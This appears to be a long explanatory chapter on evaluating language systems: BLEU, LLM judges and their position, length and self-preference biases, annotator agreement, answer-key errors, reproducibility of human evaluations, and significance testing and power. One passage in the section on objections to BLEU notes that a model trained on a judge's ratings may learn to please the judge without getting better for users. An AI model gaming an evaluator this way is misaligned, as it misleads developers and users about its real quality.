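Marie and colleagues suspect that researchers kept using BLEU to compare their results with older ones, or because a difference in BLEU felt more familiar. Reviewers could also discourage change, as one did in 2017 by writing of being "rather suspicious" of a paper that reported another metric, METEOR, but not BLEU. Individual researchers therefore had good reasons to report BLEU, even if another metric would have been better for the field.

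### LLM judges

An LLM judge does not need a reference. The evaluator writes a prompt with the original request, one or more outputs and a criterion, such as accuracy or helpfulness. The judge gives each output a score, often from 1 to 5, or picks the better of two. The evaluator then averages the scores or counts the wins. For the sentence about the committee, the prompt would contain the original sentence and both translations. A capable judge should reject the translation that leaves out "not", even though it shares far more words with the reference.

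LLM judges spread quickly in dialogue research but more slowly in translation. *Order in the Evaluation Court*, a survey of text-generation papers by Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, found that over 40% of dialogue papers used a judge by 2025. Only 31 translation papers had used one since 2020, most of them in 2025, while 87.4% of all translation papers in that period used BLEU.

In the survey, 433 papers used both LLM judges and human evaluation, and 254 of them (58.7%) compared the results. The other 179 apparently did not. The survey's summary gives the share that made this comparison as under 8% because it counts all 3,334 papers on the 30 most common generation tasks, most of which did not use both kinds of evaluation. A language model extracted these counts from the papers, so they are approximate.

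When researchers did compare automatic judges with people, agreement was moderate. Average correlations for overall quality ranged from 0.47 to 0.71, depending on the type of correlation. They ranged from 0.35 to 0.54 for coherence and were about 0.35 for fluency. Between three and eight studies covered factuality and adequacy, so much less is known about these criteria, which matter a lot to users.

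Yang and colleagues also argue that LLM judges and people respond to different things. In dialogue papers, LLM judges mostly rated qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, while people rated appropriateness and naturalness. But researchers chose which qualities each group rated, so this difference doesn't show whether LLM judges and people would disagree about the same text. The direct correlations are better evidence of this.

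### Position, length and self-preference

Judges can have biases that a word-matching formula does not, such as position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because it comes first or second. Suppose a judge can tell which answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs and picks the first one in the other 40. If model A's answers always come first, and A's answer is better in 30 of the 60, the judge gives A 70 wins and model B 30. If the evaluator runs each pair in both orders and counts a tie whenever the verdict changes, the result is 30 wins each and 40 ties.

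A judge may also favour longer answers. This bias is harder to correct, because a longer answer may be better. Comparing answers of similar length helps but leaves out many pairs. BLEU does not have this bias, since extra words that match nothing lower its precision.

Self-preference is a judge model's bias towards its own output or that of a related model. Suppose a model gives its own answers an average score of 4.5 and a rival's 4.0. The gap could come from bias or from better answers, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. If people give both sets an average of 4.2, bias is the more likely explanation. Using a judge from another company reduces the risk but does not remove it, because both models may have learned the same preferences from similar text.

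### Which objections to BLEU still apply?

LLM judges avoid BLEU's most obvious weakness because they can recognise that "rejected" means "did not approve" and need not weight every word equally. They can also evaluate text without references, and Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, considers reference-free evaluation necessary for current models. If a model may write better than the person who wrote the reference, it makes little sense to mark it down for differing from that reference.

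But the objection that BLEU was unfair to some types of system still applies to language models used as judges. BLEU underrated Systran because Systran worked differently from statistical systems, and a judge may overrate models that write as it does. Developers can also train a model on a judge's ratings, just as builders of statistical systems tuned them to raise BLEU scores. The model may then learn to produce what the judge rates highly without getting better for users.

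The problems with validation carry over too. A judge that agrees with people about news summaries may not agree with them about medical advice, just as BLEU's agreement changed from year to year. One terrible system can inflate a judge's correlation as easily as it inflated BLEU's. A judge's verdicts can also change with the wording of the prompt or when a company updates the model, while BLEU with fixed settings always gives the same text the same score. (Researchers have not always used the same settings.)

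### The case for judges

The best argument for LLM judges is that the older metrics were often worse or were unusable. BLEU needs a reference, and no small set of references can cover all the good answers to a request for advice. Reiter's review found that BLEU agreed poorly with human judgment outside translation. LLM judges' average correlations of 0.47 to 0.71 for overall quality look better, but the comparison is rough because the studies involved different texts, systems and human judges. A fair comparison would score the same outputs with both BLEU and LLM judges.

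The results also depend on the task. Reiter thinks judges work well in some cases and not in others, and complains that many researchers do not check whether judges work in their own case. Yang and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 20 evaluation tasks that also found large differences. They recommend using judges to check whether an output follows instructions or has the right format, and people to evaluate creativity and safety.

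For example, their own survey checked LLM answers against human ones. The LLMs answered yes-or-no questions about thousands of papers, which is simpler than rating quality but raises the same problem. Two people read each of 110 papers, a third settled disagreements, and the survey compared the final answers with the models' combined ones. On whether a paper used an LLM judge, the models matched the final answer 95% of the time, while the first two readers agreed with each other 89% of the time. On whether a paper was about generating text, the models matched the final answer 77% of the time, and the first two readers agreed 82% of the time. No model could have matched both readers on the other 18% of papers.

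## How reliable are the human judgments used as the standard?

Two readers who agree 82% of the time may be agreeing only by chance. If each answered "yes" for a random 90% of the papers without reading them, both would say "yes" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both would say "no" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), for a total agreement of 82%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged researchers studying discourse and dialogue to correct for chance agreement between annotators by using kappa. This statistic was already common in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts such as newspaper articles. Discourse and dialogue researchers had once printed examples and left readers to decide whether the analysis was plausible. By the 1990s they were reporting agreement between annotators, but in at least four ways that could not be compared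 with one another. One method matched each annotator against the majority opinion, which guarantees at least 50% agreement on a yes-or-no question.

The formula for kappa is

K = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

where P(A) is the share of items on which the annotators agree and P(E) is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for total agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

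Say two annotators label 100 comments as neutral or hostile. They both choose "neutral" for 85 and "hostile" for 5, and they disagree on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90% of the comments, but each used "neutral" 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%:

K = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Kappa is low because the annotators often disagreed about the rare label. Each labeled ten comments as hostile, but only five of those were the same. If both had used the two labels equally often, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% observed agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

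Carletta passed on a rule of thumb from content analysis that kappa above 0.8 is good and 0.67 to 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. Other papers soon adopted it, including *A Corpus-Based Investigation of Definite Description Use* in 1997. But the thresholds came with the caveats that how much agreement is enough depends on what the labels are for, and that some tasks are harder than others. Kappa also depends on what counts as an item. Two annotators dividing a conversation into topics might agree on 20 boundaries and each mark 5 more that the other does not. If boundaries can fall only between clauses, at 100 possible places, kappa is 0.73. If they can fall between any two words, at 1,000 places, the same marks give 0.79, because there are 900 more places where neither annotator marked a boundary.

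A single agreement score also doesn't show why annotators disagree. Two careless annotators who make random mistakes can have the same kappa as two careful ones who consistently interpret "hostile" differently. More labels per comment would help with the random mistakes, but not with the difference in interpretation.

### Noise or information?

When annotators disagree, most benchmarks keep only the majority answer. This makes sense if the minority made mistakes, as people do when they are tired, badly paid or working from vague instructions. But some items are ambiguous, and on questions such as what counts as hate speech, people from different backgrounds may hold different views.

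Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, tried this out on WiC, a benchmark that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts. Its creators took the contexts from sources such as dictionaries and assumed that their examples would separate the senses clearly. At a conference in Copenhagen, 25 people judged six of the items. On three of them, most people disagreed with the answer key:

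| Two uses of the word | "Same" | "Different" | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line was dead / a dedicated line | 11 | 14 | Same |
| Fall asleep / she fell to pieces | 7 | 17 | Same |
| A depressing picture of life / no clear picture of himself | 18 | 7 | Different |

Six items are far too few to estimate how many of WiC's labels are doubtful. But on the first item, 14 of 25 people answered "different", and a system that gives the same answer gets no credit.

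Some researchers therefore want benchmarks to keep every annotator's answer and to score systems against the full range of answers. Röttger and colleagues, whom Declerck and colleagues cite, suggest choosing between two approaches at the start of a project. In the prescriptive approach, researchers write down one interpretation and train annotators to apply it, as the MUC-3 organisers did with their rules for what counted as terrorism. Disagreement between annotators is then a fault. In the descriptive approach, researchers ask annotators what they think and record the variety of answers as a finding. The dispute is thus partly about what the labels are for.

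### Errors in the answer key

Other labels are wrong. In one passage from MultiRC, a reading test, an art collector dies at the age of 81. The answer key marks "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct but "81" and "80" as incorrect. For another item, it marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect.

Wrong labels can lower people's scores more than systems' scores. A careful reader who answers correctly is marked wrong, while a system trained on similar data may have learned the annotators' habits. Nangia and Bowman examined this in 2019 by keeping only the GLUE items on which all five of their annotators agreed. People's lead over the systems grew by more than 3 points on average. On some tasks the systems did worse on these clear items than on the full test, which suggests that they had learned quirks of the data.

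*CrossWeigh* (Wang et al., 2019) found label mistakes in about 5.4% of the test sentences in the 2003 name-finding task, at a time when the best systems had an F1 of around 93. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer or unclear wording, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions it checked.

A few errors in a test hardly matter when systems score 60%, but they can hide real differences between systems that score close to 100%. Vendrow and colleagues showed this in 2025 by removing or correcting faulty questions in GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. On the original test, Llama 3.1 405B and the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet each got 45 questions wrong. On the cleaned version, Llama got 17 wrong and Claude got 2 wrong.

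### Rating generated text

Generated text usually has no answer key, so researchers ask people to rate it for qualities such as fluency. To find out what these ratings measured, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues read 165 papers published between 2000 and 2019 at specialist conferences on text generation (*Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, 2020). The papers used 204 names for what the reviewers judged to be 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" alone had 15 different meanings. In some papers it was close to grammaticality, and in others it included readability or how human the text seemed. More than half of the papers defined none of the qualities they evaluated.

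The figure of 71 itself depends on the reviewers' judgment. When they tested their own agreement on which quality a paper had measured, the five most consistent reviewers scored only 0.25 on a scale similar to kappa's. They blamed this partly on the papers' lack of detail. On simpler questions, such as what kind of rating scale a paper used, the same five scored 0.64 to 0.73. They described this as "very good", although 0.64 is below the threshold for even tentative conclusions.

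People may not give useful answers even when the question is clear. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 crowd workers whether short stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a machine. Workers who saw texts by GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time. For those who saw texts by GPT-3, a model from 2020, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than chance, and agreement between workers was close to zero.

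Accuracy at chance level could mean that GPT-3 wrote as well as people did, or that the workers missed the differences. Their comments suggest that they often focused on the wrong features. They mentioned form, such as spelling and style, nearly twice as often as content, although GPT-3 was already fluent and its errors were more often factual. They also disagreed about whether spelling mistakes were a sign of a human author or a machine.

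Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new workers. Showing workers three practice texts with explanations worked best, but it raised accuracy only to 55%, and the gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately. They recommended moving away from small evaluations by untrained readers and considering how useful a text is instead of how human it seems. Newer models write much better than GPT-3, so quick impressions of their text are probably even less informative.

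### Trying to repeat human evaluations

If a human evaluation is reliable, another group should be able to run it again and reach the same conclusion. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, set out to organise such repetitions across many laboratories. They searched two leading venues for papers from 2018 to 2022, and most of the candidates dropped out before anyone could repeat anything:

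| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Mentions "human evaluation" and "participants" | 177 |
| Reports a new evaluation that others could afford and staff | 116 |
| Author replied to emails | 45 |
| Author supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| All the required details became clear for at least one experiment | 15 |

Public information alone would have been enough to repeat the human evaluations in fewer than 5% of the 116 papers. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, checked this estimate on a separate random sample of 20 papers and again got 5%, or one paper. The missing details were often basic. For example, 59 of the 116 papers did not make clear how many people had taken part. Authors who replied but could not help most often said that they had moved on, usually from a graduate student position, and that nobody had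 kept the files. Some company researchers could not share material for business reasons. Without this information, nobody can check the original results, though this does not show that they were wrong.

Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024) report in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* that all six experiments chosen for repetition had at least one flaw. In one, the program that counted factual errors kept only the last error in each sentence. Another had people type their ratings for several sentences into one box, separated by commas, and some typed two ratings for three sentences.

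In another paper, the researchers threw out ratings that were too far from the median, using a much stricter cut-off than usual. If four people rate a sentence 1, 1, 2 and 0, the usual cut-off would keep all four ratings, but this one discards the 2 and the 0, leaving perfect agreement.

Some flaws were minor, such as a wrong number in the text. The six papers came from researchers who had kept their files and were willing to help, so Thomson and colleagues saw no reason to expect fewer flaws in other papers.

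### When the repetition disagrees

Repetitions have ranged from nearly perfect to contradictory. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, describe one in which seven people picked the best and worst of four summaries. The repetition put the systems in the same order, with almost identical scores. In another experiment, two people checked computer-written definitions of scientific terms for factual errors. The table gives the share of definitions in which both found an error, with the results from two LLMs that the organisers later gave the same task:

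| System | Original | Repetition | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% | 25% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 35% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 85% |

In the original evaluation, DExperts made by far the most errors, but in the repetition the three systems were about equally bad. The LLMs agreed with the original order, so the organisers thought it was more likely to be right. They added that the repetition was not necessarily careless, since its two evaluators may just have been unusual. Using LLMs to check human judgments is a little circular, because researchers normally validate LLM judges by comparing them with people.

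The number of evaluators seems to matter. Across three years of these repetitions, 14 evaluations had at least seven evaluators, and in 13 of them the spread between the original and repeated scores was under 23% of their average. Evaluations with three or fewer possible answers also tended to give similar scores when repeated, while in the two that repeated worst, people had to count things. But these features often occurred together, so it is hard to separate their effects.

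*ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) repeated a study of fluency and likewise concluded that the original had too few ratings. It also tried a different definition of fluency and found that the task might be quite ambiguous.

Better records would at least make experiments easier to repeat. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) offers a standard form for describing an experiment, based partly on work by Howcroft and colleagues. Many conferences now require a checklist too, but *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) points out that authors fill in these checklists themselves and reviewers rarely check them.

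### What "human performance" means

On a language benchmark, "human performance" usually means the score of some crowd workers on some of the questions. By 2023 the human entry had fallen to eighth place on SuperGLUE, and one of the top five systems beat it on six of the ten tasks. Declerck and colleagues examined how SuperGLUE's creators and others had measured the human scores.

On most tasks, people answered only a sample of the test questions. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they answered 100 of the 3,245 and scored 89.0%, while the best of the top five systems scored 92.4% on the full set. A different sample of 100 could easily have moved the human score by 3 points. The people's pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and the MultiRC researchers did not report it.

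Tasks also differed in how they combined people's answers. WiC's human score of 80% is an average over individuals, whereas most other tasks used a majority vote. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their average score is 80%, but their majority vote is right 94% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people often get the same questions wrong. SQuAD's first version scored one person's answer against the others' answers, which probably understated human performance.

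Declerck and colleagues concluded that claims of superhuman performance were not yet well supported, but that they could not claim the opposite either. They also argued that the systems' scores were often too high because of annotation artifacts and overlap between training and test data. To make the human figure fairer, they wanted benchmark creators to train and pay people properly, test them on the same items as the systems and publish each person's answers. Anyone could then calculate the average, majority-vote and best individual scores and see which a model had beaten.

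## Is the difference between two systems larger than chance?

Publishing every answer shows which system scored higher on one set of questions, but the order might change on another set. If system A answers 400 of 500 questions correctly and system B answers 385, A may be better, or the questions may happen to suit it.

To test for significance, a researcher assumes that the two systems do not really differ and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Most researchers call the difference significant if this probability, the p-value, is below 0.05. Speech researchers had suitable tests by 1989, and the Message Understanding Conferences had a more general one soon afterwards. In the 2020s, researchers were still urging their colleagues to use such tests.

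### Same scores, different verdicts

Gillick and Cox (1989), in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, presented two tests for comparing speech recognisers on the same data. One was McNemar's test, an older method for items that are simply right or wrong. As Appalachian State University's *McNemar's Test* explains, it ignores the items on which both systems get the same result and checks whether the others favour each system equally often:

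z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here b is the number of items that only A gets right, and c is the number that only B gets right. If the systems are equally good, z will fall outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time.

The two scores do not settle the result. Here are two ways in which A could get 400 questions right and B 385:

| | Dissimilar systems | Similar systems |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 340 | 375 |
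| Only A right | 60 | 25 |
| Only B right | 45 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 55 | 90 |
| z | 1.46 | 2.54 |
| p-value | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The dissimilar systems disagree on 105 questions. If each disagreement were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 45 would occur about one time in six. The similar systems disagree on only 35, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur about one time in 60. The p-values in the table are slightly lower because the formula for z is an approximation. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only "80%" and "77%".

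McNemar's test requires a system's errors to be independent, so Gillick and Cox recommended it for recognising isolated words. In connected speech, one misrecognised word can lead to another, so they proposed a matched-pairs test that compares the number of errors in each stretch of speech. Suppose system A averages 0.3 fewer errors per stretch than system B over 100 stretches, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1.2. The standard error, the typical amount by which such an average is off, is 1.2 / √100 = 0.12. A's lead is 2.5 times that, so it is significant.

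Marcus (1989), in *Significance tests for comparing speech recognizer performance using small test sets*, cited Gillick and Cox and proposed tests that also use each recogniser's confidence. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, compared five tests for machine learning. For algorithms that researchers can run only once, McNemar's test was the only one with an acceptable rate of false positives, which are significant results where no real difference exists.

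### Shuffling the results at MUC-3

McNemar's test does not suit every metric. Precision, for example, depends on how many answers a system chooses to give, so there is no fixed list of items to mark right or wrong. For MUC-3, Chinchor and colleagues used a method called approximate randomization, which they took from a 1989 statistics book by Noreen. If two systems are equally good, swapping their results on some of the messages should make little difference. To compare the recall of systems X and Y, they did the following:

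1. For each of the 100 test messages, record how many answers were possible and how many each system gave, got right and got partly right.
2. Add up the counts and calculate the difference in recall between X and Y, ignoring which is higher.
3. Toss a simulated coin for each message. If it lands heads, swap the two systems' counts for that message.
4. Calculate the difference in recall between the two mixed systems that result.
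5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 9,999 shuffles, and count those with a difference at least as large as the real one.
6. Add 1 to this count and divide by 10,000 to get the p-value.

If 49 shuffles match or exceed the real difference, the p-value is 50 / 10,000, or 0.005. The same procedure works for precision, F1 or any other score calculated from the counts.

For the same overall difference, the test gives a lower p-value when one system is consistently better across many messages. Chinchor and colleagues imagine a system that gets 15 of 20 answers right on each of 50 messages, for a precision of 75%. A second system does the same except on one message, where all 20 of its answers are wrong, so its precision is 73.5%. The test flips a coin for each message to decide whether to swap the two systems' answers, but one of the mixed systems always gets the bad message. The difference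 is therefore always 1.5 points, and the p-value is 1. If the weaker system instead loses one answer on each of 15 messages, its precision is still 73.5%, but a shuffle reproduces the full difference only if the coins for those 15 messages all land the same way, which has a probability of 1 in 16,384.

The 15 systems in MUC-3 formed 105 pairs. Chinchor and colleagues preferred a strict significance cutoff of 0.01. At that cutoff, 33 pairs differed significantly in both recall and precision, 60 in only one of them, and 12 in neither. They added that the significance test could not show whether the 100 messages in the evaluation were typical of other text.

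The organisers kept the method for later conferences and also used it to compare metrics. On English business news in 1993, one error measure separated 55 pairs of systems and another separated only 29. Chinchor, in *The Statistical Significance of the MUC-5 Results*, wrote that the second measure separated fewer pairs because it ignored spurious information in a system's output.

In 1995 MUC-6 included a name-recognition task, similar to that of the company-name program, with 20 entries. *Statistical Significance of MUC-6 Results*, by Chinchor, reports tests on pairs of entries, using 10,000 shuffles per pair and again a cutoff of 0.01. The best entry had an F1 of 96.42. The next two, at 95.66 and 94.92, were not significantly worse, but the fourth, at 94.00, was. Further down, two systems with scores of 67.62 and 59.38 did not differ significantly, although they were more than 8 points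 apart, so no fixed margin could separate the significant differences from the rest.

Most of the entries fell into large, overlapping groups of statistically indistinguishable systems. System A might be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, even though A was significantly better than C. Chinchor warned readers not to treat the numerical order of the scores as a ranking. Even the strict cutoff might have counted too many differences as significant, because people also differ in how they interpret a task and write its answer key, and the machines were already close to human performance on name recognition.

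### The case made again

Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, cited the MUC-3 work and showed what happened when researchers chose the wrong test. Many common tests treat the two systems' results as independent. But systems tested on the same items often succeed and fail on the same ones, which makes the difference between them less variable:

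s² = s₁² + s₂² − 2 × r × s₁ × s₂

Here s is the standard error of the difference, s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the systems' results. Yeh compared two different methods of finding grammatical relations, such as subjects and objects, on ten sets of relations. The median r was 0.38. Between variants of a single method, r was usually above 0.50. In the example of A and B, r is 0.38 for the dissimilar systems and 0.80 for the similar ones. A test that assumed an r of 0 would give a p-value of about 0.25 for both pairs and fail to detect the difference between the similar systems.

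In one of Yeh's own comparisons, one method had a precision of 49% and the other 64%. A chi-squared test, which assumes independence, gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20, while a randomization test gave less than 0.04. The chi-squared test was a poor choice here and would have hidden what was probably a real improvement, which is the opposite of the error that critics of evaluation usually worry about, false claims of progress.

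Translation researchers had a similar difficulty with BLEU, which is not an average of sentence scores. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, proposed the paired bootstrap. From a test set of 300 sentences, the researcher draws 300 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some sentences appear several times and others not at all. The researcher calculates both systems' BLEU scores on this new set and repeats the process, say, 1,000 times. If one system scores higher at least 950 times, the researcher concludes that it is better.

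Koehn checked the bootstrap's conclusions against results on 30,000 sentences, which he treated as the truth. Conclusions with a confidence of 90% to 94.9% were right 95% of the time.

A year later, Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, complained that translation papers were reporting gains as small as 0.3 BLEU points at confidence levels as low as 70%. They also found the bootstrap less conservative than randomization. They built six essentially equivalent versions of a translation system and compared one with the other five. The bootstrap gave p-values below 0.015 in three comparisons, whereas randomization never gave one below 0.025. Five comparisons are not many, but textbooks had also warned that the bootstrap is less conservative.

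Riezler and Maxwell then pointed out what happens when researchers run many tests. If no systems really differ, the chance of at least one false positive in k comparisons is roughly

1 − (1 − cutoff)ᵏ

With 15 systems and 105 comparisons, as at MUC-3, the chance of at least one false positive if no systems truly differ is 99.5% for a cutoff of 0.05 and about 65% for the 0.01 cutoff used there. These figures are approximate because comparisons that share a system are not independent. A common remedy is to divide the cutoff by the number of comparisons, which lowers 0.05 to about 0.0005. Riezler and Maxwell noted that such strict cutoffs can require unrealistically large differences and that statisticians have other tests for multiple comparisons.

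### Rules of thumb and free choices

By 2012 many researchers relied on rules of thumb, such as treating a gain of 0.5 BLEU points as significant. Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein (2012), in *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP*, tested these rules on many pairs of systems. The rules were fairly accurate for one test set but not across test sets of different sizes, according to notes by a reading group at ÚFAL (2013), a linguistics institute in Prague. On 2,034 sentences of German-to-English translation, a gain had to reach about 0.37 points to be significant if the two systems were unrelated, and 0.28 if they were related.

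A blog post, *p-values, CDF's, NLP etc*, by Brendan O'Connor, complained that the researchers had drawn ten graphs to rediscover a basic statistical fact. For a simple average, the standard error of a difference is

standard deviation of the per-item differences / √(number of items)

A test set four times as large therefore halves the standard error, and no single size of gain can serve as the threshold for significance on every test set. Berg-Kirkpatrick replied in the comments that the standard deviation differs for every pair of systems, so nobody could have known in advance that a shared threshold would work even roughly. The reply seems right about that finding, but researchers could have seen from the formula that a threshold from one test set should not be applied to another.

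Søgaard, Johannsen and colleagues (2014), in *What's in a p-value in NLP?*, examined choices that researchers make before they run a significance test. They compared two programs that label words by part of speech, using ten datasets. By overall accuracy, the programs differed significantly on three datasets. A researcher who could choose among three reasonable metrics could find a significant difference on nine, and one who picked a convenient maximum sentence length could find one on eight. Adding more test data made a significant result disappear on six datasets.

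They also reexamined the two best systems from the 2003 name-finding task. The p-value for the difference in F1 was about 0.15, so the winner was not significantly better than the runner-up. If a researcher could choose between F1 and scores for separate types of name, the average p-value was 0.02.

The early work had a patchy influence on later papers. Yeh cites the MUC-3 paper, as do Riezler and Maxwell, but Koehn does not, nor do Søgaard and colleagues. None of the four papers cites Gillick and Cox. Yeh's paper is therefore a recurrence, while Koehn's looks more like a rediscovery within NLP, although the bootstrap came from statistics, where it had a long history. Riezler and Maxwell showed that the MUC method also works for BLEU, but translation researchers adopted the bootstrap as their usual test. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a blog post about translation, criticizes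 how "laughably easy" it can be to get significant results with the bootstrap.

### How large does a test have to be?

A difference that is not significant may still be real, because the test may be too small to detect it. Statistical power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size. Koehn's experiments measured it, although the paper did not use the term. The table shows how often the bootstrap correctly identified the better of two systems with 95% confidence:

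| Real difference in BLEU | 100 sentences | 300 sentences | 600 sentences | 3,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 7% | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| 1.5 points | 33% | 60% | 84% | 100% |
| 2.0 points | 31% | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| 4.3 points | 85% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is based on only ten test sets per pair, and the results depend on how similar the systems are. Still, the figures suggest that a 300-sentence test was of little use for detecting a gain of half a point.

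In 2020 Card and colleagues showed that NLP experiments commonly had too little statistical power to detect real differences between systems reliably. They estimated that a translation test of 2,000 sentences has about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of one BLEU point. Several GLUE tasks had test sets too small for most attempted comparisons with the best models.

Power also depends on how often the systems disagree. If A's true lead over B is 3 points, a test of 500 questions will detect it about 31% of the time for the dissimilar systems and 72% of the time for the similar ones. An 80% chance of detecting a one-point lead would require about 5,500 questions for the similar systems and about 16,500 for the dissimilar ones, slightly more than all of MMLU.

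Low power also exaggerates the differences that researchers find. With 500 questions, the dissimilar systems must score about 4 points apart for the difference to be significant. If A is really only one point better, any significant result in its favour overstates its lead at least fourfold.

Søgaard and colleagues used power to estimate how many published findings are true. They assumed that for every 10 new methods that really improve on the best existing system, researchers try 100 that do not, and that tests have a power of 50%. With a cutoff of 0.05, tests would detect 5 of the 10 real improvements and also 5 false ones, so half of the significant results would be wrong. With a cutoff of 0.0025, there would be only 0.25 false improvements for every 5 real ones, so about 95% of the findings would be true.

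Søgaard and colleagues called their assumptions "somewhat arbitrary". The calculation for the stricter cutoff also keeps the power at 50%, which would require larger test sets. On the same test sets, the power would fall to about 14%, so researchers would find only one or two of the 10 real improvements, and about 85% of their findings would be true.

### Questions that come in groups

A larger test set helps less if its items resemble one another. Chinchor and colleagues raised this problem at MUC-3. The answer key had 128 filled templates, and at least 30 of them described the same event as another template. If a system's success depended on the event, the test set was effectively smaller than it looked, and a difference between two systems could appear significant when it was not.

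Yeh acknowledged that none of the tests in the 2000 paper could handle dependence between test items, and left the problem for future work. Koehn found this dependence in translation. One system's BLEU score ranged from 21 to 37 on blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, because neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic and style, but only from 27 to 31 on sets of 300 sentences spread across the whole collection. Zhu (2020), in *On the Statistical Significance Testing for Natural Language Processing*, considers a "block" bootstrap, which redraws groups of related items together instead of one at a time.

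The problem returned with LLM benchmarks, many of which ask several questions about the same passage. In 2024 Evan Miller, of the AI company Anthropic, set out a statistical approach to evaluating LLMs that allowed for such groups. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set that someone could have asked. The standard error of a score p on n independent questions is then

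√(p × (1 − p) / n)

System A scored 80% on 500 questions, so its standard error is 1.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 76.5% to 83.5%. If researchers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true score.

Now suppose that the 500 questions come from 100 passages, with five questions each. A standard formula multiplies the square of the standard error by

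1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of questions per passage and ρ is the correlation between results on the same passage. If ρ is 0.5, the multiplier is 3. The standard error rises from 1.8 to 3.1 points, and the interval now runs from 73.9% to 86.1%. If ρ were 1, a model would get either all five questions on a passage right or all five wrong, and 500 questions would tell the researcher no more than 100. On some popular benchmarks, Miller found that allowing for groups more than tripled the standard error.

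Miller also recommended comparing two models question by question, for the reason Yeh gave in 2000, and calculating the power of a test before running it.

### Very small benchmarks

Miller's formulas assume that an average score roughly follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for benchmarks with thousands of questions. In 2025 Bowyer and colleagues objected that many newer benchmarks are small and specialised. They advised against the normal approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because it usually makes the error bars much too narrow.

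Suppose a model answers all 30 questions on a mathematics test correctly. The formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. If the model answers 28 correctly, the 95% interval runs from 84% to 102%, although no score can exceed 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommended other methods that are just as easy to apply. One of them, the Wilson interval, gives a range of 89% to 100% for the perfect score.

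McNemar's formula for comparing two systems can also give too small a p-value when the systems disagree on only a few questions. If system A alone is right on five questions and system B alone on none, the formula gives a z of 2.24 and a p-value of 0.025. But if the systems were equally good, each of those five questions would be equally likely to favor either one, like a coin flip. Five coins all land the same way one time in 16, so the exact p-value is 0.0625, and the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level.

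The objection does not affect Miller's main advice, which was to report uncertainty. Most benchmark papers still do not. Only 16.0% of those in Bean and colleagues' review used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Statistical testing can be common in language research, however. Sakai surveyed 1,055 papers on document search and found that about 75% used some kind of significance test. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a paper that introduces a benchmark may not set out to show that one system is better than another.

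### Significant, but does it matter?

Some critics doubt that more significance tests are the right remedy. O'Connor's post calls getting the direction of a difference right "an awfully minimal requirement" for an important result. With enough data, almost any difference becomes significant. Suppose two models answer the same 100,000 questions, and only the first is right on 3,600 of them and only the second on 3,400. The p-value is about 0.02, but the first model leads by only 0.2 percentage points, which few users would notice.

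O'Connor prefers standard errors and confidence intervals, which show how large the difference might be. A's 3-point lead has a 95% interval of −1.0 to 7.0 when the systems are dissimilar and 0.7 to 5.3 when they are similar. The second interval excludes zero, which agrees with the significance test, but it also shows that A's advantage could be less than one point.

As Yeh observed, researchers want to know how likely it is that the new method is better, but a p-value measures how surprising the results would be if it were not. Bayesian methods can estimate the probability that the method is better, but the researcher has to state some assumptions in advance. If the researcher considers every possible split of the disagreements equally likely before seeing the results, the probability that A is better is about 93% for the dissimilar systems and 99% for the similar ones. To judge whether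 the lead is large enough to matter, the researcher can also calculate the probability that A is at least one point better, which is roughly 84% and 96%, respectively. Different assumptions will give different probabilities, but the choice matters less as the test set grows.

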